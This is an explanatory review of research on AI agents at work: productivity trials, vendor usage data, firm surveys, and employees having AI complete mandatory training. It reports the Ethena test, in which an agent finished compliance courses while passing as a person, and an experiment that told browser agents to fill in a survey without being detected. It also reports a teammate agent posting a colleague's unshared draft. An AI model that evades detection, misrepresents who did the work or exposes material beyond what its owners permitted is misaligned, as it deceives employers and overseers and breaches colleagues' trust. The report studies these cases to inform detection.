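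Trials of teamwork with AI have had mixed results. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, put 2,234 people in teams with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements. Those with an agent made 50% more advertisements per worker. Their advertisements had better text but worse images, and were more alike. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI tool and required some of them to work in pairs and follow a set procedure for using it. Those pairs wrote worse documents, so a rule about how to use AI is worth testing before a firm imposes it.

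*Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026), a trial registered at Harvard Business School, may provide more direct evidence. It planned to assign about 2,000 employees of one large company to four groups in February 2026, to compare agents built with local knowledge, a centrally built agent and ordinary Copilot. No results had appeared by early December. In another registered trial, *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026), a consulting firm invites about 5,000 employees to train agents on their own knowledge. Its main outcome is whether they agree, and it runs until July 2027.

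None of the completed trials covers expense claims, timesheets or access reviews. The access-rules trial comes closest, and the table lists it with the other trials of workplace software.

| Trial | Design | Sample | Gain | Quality | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues | Agent suggests access rules, about an hour | 162 freelance administrators | 43% less time at equal accuracy (35% unadjusted) | Score up 48% | Microsoft, on its own product |
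| Bono | Agent sorts suspicious emails, one queue of 25 | 167 security analysts | 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute, by calculation | More harmless emails cleared, more false "safe" verdicts missed | Microsoft, on its own product |
| Wang and colleagues | Agent handles standard chats under supervision, 17 days | 647 workers | Chats 3.2% shorter overall | Ratings down 0.41 on the agent's type of chat, up 0.09 on others | Alibaba, on its own system |
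| Ni and colleagues | Assistant suggests replies, four weeks | 5,940 new workers | Chats 1.1% shorter | Ratings up 0.04, but down for the best workers | Alibaba, on its own system |
| Dillon and colleagues | Assistant in email, meetings and documents, six months | 7,137 workers at 66 firms | 1.3 hours a week less email | Not measured | Microsoft, on its own product |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Agent conducts job interviews, humans decide | About 70,000 applications | 12% more job offers | 17% more applicants hired and still employed after a month | Universities, Google Cloud and the Swiss National Science Foundation, with data from the recruitment company |

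### What short trials miss

Workers' habits change during a trial. Use of Alibaba's assistant rose over its four-week trial, and the increase came from workers who sent its suggestions unedited. They may have learned which suggestions to trust, or they may have stopped reading closely. Weekly use of Copilot, by contrast, fell from a peak of 55% to about 37%. Many experiments are far shorter than either trial. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), for example, randomised access to 13 AI models for tasks that took participants about 26 minutes each.

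Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. The 79 administrators with Microsoft's agent completed 316 tasks in total. If the agent caused a disastrous error in one of every thousand tasks, there would have been only a 27% chance of even one occurring during the trial. Alibaba's trials were large enough to catch rarer problems, but they counted repeat contacts only within three or seven days, and some errors may surface much later, such as a wrong tax number that an auditor finds after a year.

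Short trials, like the simulated workplaces, do not show what happens when a firm redesigns a process around the tool, for instance by dropping an approval step.

People in a trial also have unusual reasons to be careful. Microsoft paid its freelance administrators up to $85 for being fast and accurate, but only $35 for finishing in good faith. An employee filing a dull form gets nothing extra for checking it, so the quality measured in a trial with an agent may be better than an ordinary office would get.

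## Records of use and surveys of firms

Companies that sell agents have records of how customers use them outside experiments. These records cover far more people and longer periods than experiments do, but they have no control group. They show what people asked for but rarely whether the result was right. In surveys of firms, executives can estimate AI's effect on the whole business, but they may not know which tasks produced the gain.

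### Codex beyond programming

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as an agent for programmers, and people now also use it to draft documents, analyse spreadsheets and coordinate messages. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. In the 28 days to mid-June, 17.3% of the people who used ChatGPT or Codex through an organisation's account used Codex at least once. The share was below 1% among people with personal accounts and close to 100% among OpenAI's staff. The number of users who aren't developers grew fastest, but organisations still use Codex mostly for software work.

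A small group accounts for much of the Codex use. Among legal staff in outside organisations, Codex produced 17.6% of the text that Codex and ChatGPT wrote. For the average legal user, Codex's share was only 1.9%, because most of them never opened it.

In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes) as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many. These increases do not show that employees did proportionally more work, because an agent writes text at every step, including instructions to other programs and attempts that fail. An agent that needs three tries to fill in a form produces more tokens than one that gets it right the first time. Switching from a chatbot to an agent therefore raises the count even if the finished work stays the same, and Johnston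 and colleagues list that switch among the causes of the growth.

A model also estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of personal-account users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This measures the ambition of requests better than token counts do, but it includes requests whether or not the agent completed them.

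The growth in the use of "skills" is more relevant to routine office work. A skill is a saved set of instructions that an agent can reuse, such as a team's format for a monthly report. The share of weekly Codex users who had used a skill in the past week rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Some of these skills came with the product, so the figure overstates how many people have written down their own procedures.

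All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors from Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania. The company sells Codex and benefits if adoption appears rapid. It is also the only organization with the data, and the study describes openly how unusual OpenAI's own staff are.

### What people hand to a browser agent

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has published the most detailed breakdown of requests to a general-purpose agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) sorted every agent request from 100,000 Comet users between July and October 2025. They counted only requests in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, not ordinary questions.

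About 55% of the requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Help with course exercises was the largest single task, at 9.4% of all requests, followed by summarising research at 6.7% and writing or editing documents and forms at 6.6%. Courses as a whole made up 13%. Coursera, a marketplace for online courses, accounted for 2.0%, and Cisco's training site NetAcad for 1.8%.

The label "assist exercises" covers both explaining a question to a learner and answering it for them, so the share of requests that replaced learning is unknown. Timing also inflated the share of coursework, because Perplexity opened Comet to students worldwide in September, at the start of the academic year, and promoted it on campuses. Still, people were using agents inside course websites within months of Comet's launch, and for a browser agent, a workplace training system is much like a course website.

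Yang and colleagues excluded company accounts, so the professional requests came from people using their own accounts. Four fifths of these requests concerned everyday office tasks, such as documents and email, or job hunting and professional networking. LinkedIn was the most common site. The categories are too broad to show how many expense claims or timesheets the agent filed. The users were early adopters. The task labels chosen by the model that sorted their requests matched a reference set 81% of the time.

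Other records have similar gaps. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, notes that most research on usage covers American platforms and little covers Chinese ones.

### How Perplexity estimated the time saved

Perplexity's later product, Computer, works on longer tasks and returns finished files. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared it with Perplexity's search product, which answers questions. They found 10,000 cases in which the same user had sent nearly identical requests to both. Computer worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. They estimate that Computer cut the time per task by 87%, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94%.

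In a post also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang explains that the team listed the actions Computer had performed, set aside those that Search would have covered, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for the rest. Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. The team also assumed ten minutes of human oversight per task. Those ten minutes are all the human time in the 36-minute total, and the other 26 are the agent's running time.

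Estimating human time from the agent's own actions overstates the savings when the agent does unnecessary work. If Computer opens 12 files when a person would have opened three, the estimated human time covers all 12. Two other methods gave similar or larger savings, but one asked a model to guess the human time and the other relied on interviews with 25 active users. Yang found that Computer would still save time even if the estimated human times were seven times too high. He advises treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

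Ten minutes is also short for checking work that takes a person four and a half hours. In OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts took 27% as long to review the work as to do it. At that ratio, checking one of these tasks would take about 73 minutes, and the saving would fall from 87% to about 63%, which is still large but doesn't account for any repairs. However, an employee who does something else while the agent runs spends only the checking time on the task.

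Yang calculates that Computer costs at least as much as a person using Search when the person could do the manual steps in under 20 minutes. Many mandatory forms take less time than that.

The study's measure of quality is weaker than its measure of time. Users were dissatisfied with Computer's answers 55% less often than with Search's, but the study judged dissatisfaction by the tone of their next message, which wouldn't reflect errors they hadn't noticed. Three of the 2026 paper's four authors are Perplexity staff who work with the company's data, and the fourth, Yang, is at Harvard.

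### An agent in the team chat

Vendor logs can't show how an agent affects the people around its user. Google researchers Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied this directly in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*. The agent they studied joined the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams over five months. It had its own account and could act without being asked, for instance by scheduling a meeting or filing a bug report. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

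Opinions of the agent ranged from "lifesaver" to a nuisance that people learned to ignore. It found a month-old design document that a colleague had buried in a chat, and a fault that one participant thought no person would have looked for. Most of the trouble came from rules the teams had never written down.

The agent treated every file in a shared folder as current, so it quoted abandoned notes as if they were policy. In one team it compared successive versions of documents, mistook the differences for errors and left comments asking people to fix them. The next day, developers lost part of the morning to the string of notifications. The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 separate fault reports and turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. When a colleague asked about a poster, it posted a link to an unfinished draft that it had permission to read but that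 the creator wasn't ready to show and hadn't agreed to share.

People forgave the agent's mistakes when they felt that their team had chosen the experiment, but not when they felt that someone had imposed it on them. Several said that an agent should earn trust as a new employee would, starting with small tasks and gaining freedom as it proved reliable. This was difficult because the agent could be excellent at finding faults in code but poor at judging when to stay silent, a combination that is rare in people. One participant stopped paying attention to it after early errors, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

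Responsibility became unclear in two ways. A whole team could give the agent instructions, and one participant compared it to an intern with nine bosses. Colleagues also felt less obliged to help, because when somebody asked for help in the chat and the agent replied, they assumed that the problem was being handled. One participant called this a "bystander effect". It could cause harm in a compliance process, for example if an agent answered a question about a suspicious payment and each colleague assumed that somebody was investigating it.

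The researchers chose interviewees with both positive and negative views of the agent, so the interviews can't show how common each problem was. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, who probably tolerate experimental tools better than most office workers. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but a separate group ran the interviews and did not show them the raw answers. An agent with less freedom to speak up might have caused less disruption and found fewer faults.

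### What executives report

Three large surveys of firms covered AI in general, not only agents. All three took place mainly between November 2025 and January 2026, before most of the growth in Codex.

| Survey | Respondents | Effect so far | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Productivity up 0.29% over three years | Productivity up 1.4% and jobs down 0.7% over the next three years |
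| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 US finance executives | Productivity up 1.8% in 2025 by their own estimate, 0.6% by calculation | Up 3.0% in 2026 by their own estimate, 1.8% by calculation |
| Bonney and colleagues | About 117,000 US businesses | 18% use AI, and job cuts are rare (2%) | 22% will use AI within six months |

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the past three years. Most of those who reported an effect said it was a gain.

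The averages are based on rough categories. Executives chose between no impact, a change of up to 5% and a larger change, which the researchers counted as 0, 2.5% and 7.5%. Of the firms, 60% expected no effect on productivity in the next three years, 25% a small gain and 12% a large one. Firms expecting a large gain account for more than half of the average forecast of 1.4%, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumption that their gains average 7.5%.

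Yotzov and colleagues defend the forecasts by showing that firms in the same panels have predicted their own sales and hiring well. That is a good reason to trust the firms' forecasts of next year's sales, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of AI's effect on sales, because nobody can look up the true effect afterwards.

In the survey of finance executives, the estimated productivity gain from AI depended heavily on how productivity was defined. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, used a panel that Duke University runs with two regional Federal Reserve banks, plus some additional respondents. When asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker, respondents gave an average answer of 1.8% for 2025. The researchers also calculated an implied gain by subtracting the reported effect of AI on employment from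 its reported effect on revenue. For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.5% and cut its staff by 0.1%, the implied gain would be 0.6%, which was also the average across firms.

Baslandze and colleagues think executives notice better work before it brings in revenue. This fits their finding that, in each sector, the gain executives perceived in 2025 roughly equals the revenue-based gain they expect in 2026. But both figures come from the same people, and the second is a forecast. Executives may instead be overrating a tool they have paid for.

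The calculated figure also often misses real gains from time saved on mandatory tasks. If employees file their expenses in half the time but the firm's sales and headcount stay the same, revenue per worker doesn't change.

### How many firms use AI

Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of US firms used AI, while *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) put the share at 18%, using a US Census Bureau survey. Weighting explains part of the gap. John Haltiwanger, who worked on the Census study, said in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the figure near 80% gave more weight to firms with more employees. Weighted that way, the Census figure is 32%.

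The rest probably comes from who answered and what counted as AI. The executives could tick robotics and autonomous vehicles as well as text generation, which 41% of firms across the four countries used. The Census survey includes many tiny businesses, and only about 10% of the firms it contacted replied. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, but it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). By early May 2026 the national rate was 19.8%, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

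The Census survey asked about AI use in 15 business functions, including finance and human resources. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). The departments that run most compliance work were not among the most frequent users. Employees mainly used generative AI to write or edit (85%), look up information (50%) and analyse documents (47%). In 66% of firms, AI only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any of them.

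### Clerical jobs

The finance executives expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs by less than 0.4% in 2026. Over three years, they expect the share of routine clerical jobs to fall by more than two percentage points, mostly at large firms. These jobs made up 19% of the workforce at the average firm in the sample, so that share would shrink by roughly a tenth.

Baslandze and colleagues also asked executives to describe in their own words which roles AI would replace or improve. Office and administrative support had the worst balance of improvement to replacement, and data entry was a typical example of replaced work. Executives more often described professional, technical and sales jobs as improved. This fits the distinction between filing tasks and work that depends on judgement.

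If clerical staff leave, their employer may lose the checks they did. An accounts assistant who types in supplier invoices, for example, may also notice that the same invoice has arrived twice. An employer that counts only the typing will overestimate the saving.

### What workers report

Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 US workers in December 2025, in a monthly survey of people aged 20 to 64. Workers used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, compared with 1.5 for the executives. They expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. A British research council, the Smith Richardson Foundation and Stanford Impact Labs funded the paper, and none of them sells AI.

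Hours of use are a poor measure of hours saved, but they do set a rough limit. If workers got twice as much done per hour with AI as without it, 1.8 hours of use would add 1.8 hours of output to a 40-hour week, or 4.5%. If they got 25% more done per hour, the gain would be about 1.1%. These figures assume that nobody has to correct the AI's work. They also suit chatbots better than agents, because an agent can work for half an hour after a minute of instruction.

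Surveys in which users report how much time they save usually miss the time that other people lose. For example, Google's agent left comments on its team's documents, and people who hadn't asked for the comments had to spend time dealing with them.

### Why large gains on tasks become small gains for firms

Experiments on single tasks have found time savings of a third or more, and vendors estimate even larger savings. The executives' figures are mostly below 2%. Four possible explanations for the gap have different implications for the next few years.

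Slow adoption probably explains most of the gap in these surveys. The median firm in the finance executives' survey spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025, too little to have changed its productivity much, and planned to spend $35,000 in 2026. Of the firms that had not invested, 42% thought the technology too immature, and 36% said their staff weren't trained to use it. Johnston and colleagues show that adoption can rise quickly inside a willing organisation. In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of their AI work in Codex. By early April the share was about 20%, and within another month it was about 75%. The company was running training sessions at the time and set no limits on staff use, so adoption is likely to be slower at an ordinary employer.

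Bottlenecks are likely to last longer. In the study of software developers, a large rise in code produced only a modest rise in released software. Johnston and colleagues compare agents with the arrival of electricity in factories. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old layout. The larger gains came decades later, when they put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the work around them. An office that gives employees an agent for purchase requests but keeps three rounds of approval is likewise changing the tool and keeping the old process. Johnston and colleagues note that changing a digital process is cheaper than rebuilding a factory, so the delay may be shorter this time. In compliance work, though, the approvals that prevent fraud would have to stay.

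Rework reduces the true gain, whereas the delay in adoption only postpones it. The Google study shows how rework arises but can't show how large it is across the economy. Better models should make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may take longer to find, and more agents will produce more documents for somebody to read. Rework is also the easiest explanation for an employer to test, by counting how many forms the finance department sends back before and after employees start using agents.

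Vendors' records can overstate the work AI does, and surveys of executives can understate it. Vendors measure tokens, requests or estimated human time, all of which can rise without any more work being finished. Executives may not know how their staff use AI. Bonney and colleagues found employees using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and some of those employees worked in firms that hadn't adopted AI at all. The questions about past effects also covered three years, most of them before capable agents existed.

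The firm-level surveys are too coarse to measure savings on mandatory tasks. Suppose agents save every employee an hour a month on timesheets, expense claims and access reviews. A firm of 1,000 people would save 12,000 hours a year, which is worth a great deal of money but is only about 0.6% of working time. An executive who has to choose between "no impact" and a gain of up to 5% could reasonably choose "no impact".

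## Agents and AI tools taking employees' training

Perplexity's records show that people use browser agents for coursework, but not whether they use them for an employer's courses. There is less evidence that employees have AI complete their workplace training, and much of it comes from companies that sell training.

### The Ethena test

ChatGPT gained an agent mode in July 2025, which let it carry out tasks on web pages by itself. In August, the training vendor Ethena announced that the agent had gone through compliance courses without human help and had behaved enough like a person to avoid detection. Ethena tried several vendors' platforms, including its own, and called the problem "widespread", according to HR Brew's *Are AI agents taking your employee compliance trainings?*

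Chris Vandermarel, Ethena's vice president of marketing, told HR Brew that the tool did everything "flawlessly". Radical Compliance's *Using AI Agents to Cheat on Training* describes Ethena's own video, in which the agent takes an anti-harassment course, waits for a course video to load and answers questions about it. The agent gets one answer wrong at first but corrects it before submitting.

Ethena's article omits the names of the other platforms, the number of courses the agent attempted, how often it failed, and what the platforms did to detect it. A standard completion record doesn't show who took the course, so the agent may have needed no special skill to avoid detection. The missing success rate matters less here than it would for an expense claim, because many quizzes allow retakes. An agent that passes 70% of its attempts would pass within three tries 97% of the time if the attempts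 were independent, and somewhat less often if it kept misreading the same question.

Another training vendor, which also has a commercial interest in the matter, told Radical Compliance that its courses were probably too complex for an agent and that its systems could identify AI-generated answers. Radical Compliance doubts that employers have the same protection when they buy single courses and run them on their own learning systems. Agents have improved greatly since August 2025, and a current one could probably complete a course made of slides and multiple-choice questions.

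Ethena has a commercial interest in publicizing the problem. The article that announced its test also promotes its quizzes and policy chatbot, and Vandermarel acknowledged an advantage in taking the message to the market. But he also told HR Brew that the practice of using AI to take training was "fairly nascent" and that few employees were probably doing it yet. This is fairly credible, because a vendor has little reason to play down a problem it hopes to solve. Several compliance officers told Radical Compliance that their own staff were unlikely to bother, because the courses weren't much of a burden.

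### How many employees use AI in training

Seven months before the Ethena test, a survey of US employees had produced a much larger number, with 52% reporting that they used AI to complete mandatory training (Karmali, 2025, *Over half (52%) of American employees have used AI*). Moodle, which makes learning management software, commissioned the survey from the research firm Censuswide. Of all employees surveyed, 21% used AI for difficult questions, 19% used it for certain parts of questions, and 12% had it take the entire course.

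The three figures add up to 52%, so the headline number combines very different behaviour. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing question about data privacy may learn more than a colleague who guesses. Only the 12% clearly replaced their own participation. The survey appeared before ChatGPT had an agent mode, so most of them probably copied questions into a chatbot and clicked through the course themselves. This defeats the purpose of the course as thoroughly as using an agent would, but the 12% figure doesn't measure the use of agents.

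Moodle's staff later gave a different number without explaining the difference. Achour (2025), in *What Workplaces Miss When They Panic About AI Tools*, says that 20% of those surveyed were using AI to complete mandatory training. Achour may have counted only one of the answers, since two of them were close to 20%. The two figures could also be percentages of different groups. Achour reports that 80% of employees had taken mandatory training, and 52% of that group would be about 42% of everyone surveyed, which is still about twice Achour's figure.

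Neither account gives the sample size or the wording of the question. Moodle also has a commercial reason to publish results that make existing training look bad. Its announcement recommends personalised courses on platforms like its own, and Achour argues that employees who take shortcuts are reacting to poor design. The survey supports the claim that some employees used AI in training by early 2025, but it doesn't establish whether the share was one in eight, one in five or one in two.

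Employees also avoided training without AI, and an agent mostly lets them do so more completely. In the same survey, 46% sped up training videos or let them play while doing something else, and 14% muted their laptops or clicked through questions without taking part.

Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,037 working US adults sponsored by WalkMe, a software company. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. This could mean that people have become more honest, or that more workplaces now accept AI-generated work, so fewer people need to hide it. The figures cover work in general, and training may follow a different pattern, because an employer that welcomes an AI-drafted report can still object to an AI-completed safety course.

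### The KPMG Australia cases

The best-documented cases come from KPMG Australia, which looked for them. The Australian Financial Review reported in February 2026 that the firm had caught 28 people using AI to cheat in internal tests since July 2025, and AI Incident Database's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (2026) reproduces the report. One of the 28 was a partner and registered company auditor taking a course about AI. The course told participants to download a reference manual, which the partner uploaded to an AI tool to answer a test question. The firm's monitoring detected this the following month. The partner lost more than A$10,000 of future income and had to retake the test. The other 27 were managers or more junior staff.

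The tests are open-book, and employees may search the manual themselves but may not give it to an AI tool. People can reasonably disagree about how much that difference matters. An open-book test measures whether people can find an answer, and the tool found it for the partner. But KPMG's rule is clear, and a registered auditor could be expected to follow it.

The cases show that professionals use AI in mandatory training against the rules, but not that they delegate entire courses to agents. The reported breach concerned one question, and the partner still sat the test. An employee whose agent takes the whole course has no contact with the material.

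KPMG has about 10,000 staff and monitors more than 20,000 internal tests a year. At that rate, it would have monitored roughly 12,500 between July and mid-February, and found about one case per 450 tests. This is far below Moodle's 52%, partly because KPMG counted only proven breaches of a strict rule. It is also a minimum, because monitoring a work computer can't detect an employee photographing a question with a phone.

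KPMG Australia's chief executive said that monitoring found cases of AI cheating as soon as it began in 2024. The firm then ran an education campaign and added technology to block AI during tests, but still found 28 more cases. It also promised to publish the number of cases with its annual results. Its August 2026 results announcement (KPMG Australia, 2026) did not include the number, although the firm may have reported it elsewhere.

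Outside enforcement depended largely on rule-breakers reporting themselves. Audit firms don't have to report this kind of misconduct to ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, and individuals must report themselves to their professional body, as the partner did. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) says ASIC would take no further action until that body began disciplinary proceedings. According to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026), ASIC contacted KPMG only after a newspaper report in December, but KPMG maintains it had already told the regulator voluntarily.

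### Cheating at audit firms before AI

Auditors cheated on mandatory tests on a far larger scale before they had AI tools. Accountants Daily's *KPMG censured over ‘widespread’ internal test cheating* reports that staff at KPMG Australia shared answers by email, text message, paper and word of mouth. The firm docked the pay of 16 partners and 30 other staff and warned more than 1,000 others. One of the tests covered independence, the rules that keep auditors from having a stake in the companies they check. KPMG Australia (2021) says it reported the matter itself and made everyone take a new test in March 2020.

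The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the US, fined the firm $450,000. It later fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million, partly because that firm had repeatedly misinformed investigators. More than 500 people there had shared answers or taken tests together between 2017 and 2022, according to *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating* (Ho, 2024). In June 2025, the PCAOB announced fines totalling $8.5 million for the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY, where hundreds of people at each had also shared answers (PCAOB, 2025). Another US regulator had fined EY's American firm $100 million in 2022 for cheating on ethics exams.

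The people who cheated had professional licences to lose, and many of the tests were about integrity. The threat of punishment evidently didn't stop them. It is also hard to blame the cheating only on dull courses, although the cases don't establish why people cheated.

AI makes cheating on training easier to hide. Sharing answers takes at least two people and often leaves messages behind. KPMG Netherlands began a serious investigation only after a whistleblower came forward, and a second whistleblower exposed the head of its audit practice. An employee who has an agent complete a course needs no accomplice, so there may be no colleague to report it.

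### Browser agents and an online survey

Some agents refuse tasks that a person is supposed to do. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested this in February 2026 by asking browser agents from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Perplexity to complete a five-minute online survey about drones and privacy, the kind researchers pay people to answer.

The survey had three versions. One was ordinary, another asked respondents to agree to answer without AI, and the third blocked copying and pasting. The agents received a plain request to fill it in, a request that also gave the user's opinion of new technology, or a request to complete it without being detected. Xu and Malkin ran each combination of agent, version and request ten times, for a total of 270 runs. The table gives the number of completed surveys out of 30 for each agent and version.

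| Survey version | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17 | 0 | 21 |
| Respondents asked not to use AI | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Copying and pasting blocked | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The agents completed 63 of the 270 surveys, or 23%. Gemini refused every ordinary survey, inferring from the consent form that the researchers wanted real people's answers. Claude refused some ordinary surveys and every survey that asked respondents not to use AI. Perplexity completed seven of the surveys that asked this, but each time chose the option saying that it could not guarantee an answer without AI. Blocking paste stopped Perplexity, which entered text by pasting, but had no effect on Claude, which did not paste.

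Asking an agent to avoid detection made it less likely to finish. On the ordinary survey, this instruction reduced Claude's completions from five in ten to three, and Perplexity's from ten to two. In 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, the agents answered yes to a question about whether the respondent had used AI, although two of those answers named the wrong product.

People were less forthcoming about using AI. In an earlier part of the study, 50 people on Prolific, a site that pays participants in research, answered the ordinary survey by themselves. Their copying and pasting suggested that four had used AI, but none admitted it. This evidence was indirect, so some of the four may not have used AI.

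The refusals probably carry over only partly to workplace courses. A survey collects people's opinions, which an agent can't supply, and Claude gave that reason for some of its refusals. A multiple-choice quiz on lifting heavy boxes has correct answers, so an agent may treat it as ordinary work. In Ethena's video, ChatGPT took the course and answered the questions. But a course could open with a statement that the named employee must complete it in person, much like the request that stopped Claude in all 30 runs. An employer could easily test such a statement in its own courses with the agents its staff use.

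The experiment also covered only three products, at their default settings. Xu and Malkin warn that users could write more detailed instructions, including instructions to lie about using AI. Companies update these agents often, and an update could make them more or less likely to take a course.

### Rules and declarations

The cheapest response is a written rule that employees must take training themselves, plus a declaration in the course that they have done so. Radical Compliance recommends both but concedes that they won't necessarily stop anyone. Their main value is that an employer can discipline people who break a clear rule. Without one, an employee could plausibly say that the company encouraged AI for everything else and never excluded training.

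Employees may also be more honest in a declaration they make themselves, as the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest. A request not to use AI may be enough to make some agents stop. In the survey experiment, when Xu and Malkin asked 50 other people on Prolific not to use AI, suspected use fell from four in 50 to none, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

The argument against relying on declarations is that people who intend to cheat will sign them. The auditors who shared answers knew the rules, and KPMG already had a policy when it caught 28 people cheating. In a survey of 500 full-time US employees by Anagram, a security training company, 40% said they would knowingly break company policy to finish a task faster, HR Dive reports. An agent taking the course can also tick the declaration, unless it refuses. Employers should still have a declaration that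 says which uses of AI they forbid. A ban on all AI would cover an employee who has a chatbot translate a slide, which few employers would want to punish.

### Watching the data

Ethena and Radical Compliance suggest looking for unusual patterns in training records. Warning signs include a sudden rise in completion rates, large groups finishing in almost the same time, a jump in correct answers, and suspiciously similar answers. This needs no new software, because most learning management systems already store times and scores. It also suits an employer that wants to know whether it has a widespread problem.

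Similar completion times and higher scores are much weaker evidence against an individual. A hundred honest employees who watch the same 20-minute video will finish in about the same time, and a better course should raise scores. People who use AI may also take longer. Xu and Malkin expected AI users to finish the survey faster, but the median suspected user took about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that speed reveals AI use.

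False alarms are the larger problem when few people cheat. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 employees use an agent, and a detection system flags 18 of them along with 5% of everyone else. Of the 67 people flagged, 49 would be innocent. With a false alarm rate of 1%, about ten of the 28 people flagged would be innocent. Employers should not discipline staff on a flag alone, but they could ask those 28 a few questions about the course.

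More detailed data would help identify agents. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, pasting and mouse activity, and the two agents that worked left recognisable traces. Perplexity's text was recorded as pasted, and Claude's appeared with no keyboard activity. A bought-in course may not collect this data, and an employer that wants it has to tell staff it is recording them. The traces could also change with the next version of the agent.

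*Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) uses university students' activity in a learning system early in the semester to predict who is at risk of cheating in the final exam. It notes that programs for detecting AI-written text are too unreliable for serious decisions about academic integrity. The method predicts a risk indicator that the researchers derived from behaviour, not proven cheating. It also needs weeks of activity, which an employee who opens a 40-minute course once a year doesn't produce.

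### Blocking the tools

KPMG blocks access to AI during tests. This is reasonable when staff take tests on computers the firm controls, and it stops people who would cheat on impulse. Schools and universities sometimes go further and use locked-down browsers that block other programs during an exam. That may be worth the inconvenience for a short, important test, such as one that leads to a licence.

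Anne Solmssen, Ethena's chief technology officer, says employers shouldn't spend their time trying to stop agents from taking training, because agents will adapt faster than anyone can build controls. Her advice suits Ethena's business, but blocking copy and paste stopped one agent and had no effect on another, which supports part of what she says.

Blocking can also make honest work worse. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where they suspected 84% of respondents of using AI on the ordinary survey. When they blocked pasting, their estimate fell to at least 27.5%, but 29% of the answers were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Mechanical Turk had poor data long before AI, so employees might react better, but people who can no longer outsource a task don't automatically start paying attention to it. A ban on software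 that types or clicks could also shut out employees with disabilities who rely on such software.

### Live assessment

A conversation or a supervised test is the hardest kind of check to cheat on. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, ended remote exams late in 2025 because its safeguards couldn't keep up with cheating methods, The Irish Times reports. It had strong reasons to keep them, since they are convenient for candidates in many countries, so its decision is good evidence that online supervision was failing.

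Live assessment also shows whether the employee knows the material, even if another person or an AI agent clicked through the slides. But a ten-minute conversation with each of 1,000 employees takes about 167 hours of assessors' time and the same amount of employees' time. Assessors need to know the subject, and some employees will do badly because they are nervous or speaking a second language.

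Testing a random sample of employees would save most of that time, leaving the assessor with about eight hours of work. Suppose that a tenth of the 1,000 employees had an agent take the course, and that a short conversation reliably exposes this. If the employer talks to 50 people chosen at random, there is less than a 1% chance that it finds none of them. An honest employee who took the course in January may have forgotten it by June, so a poor answer wouldn't prove cheating, but either way it would be a reason to repeat the training.

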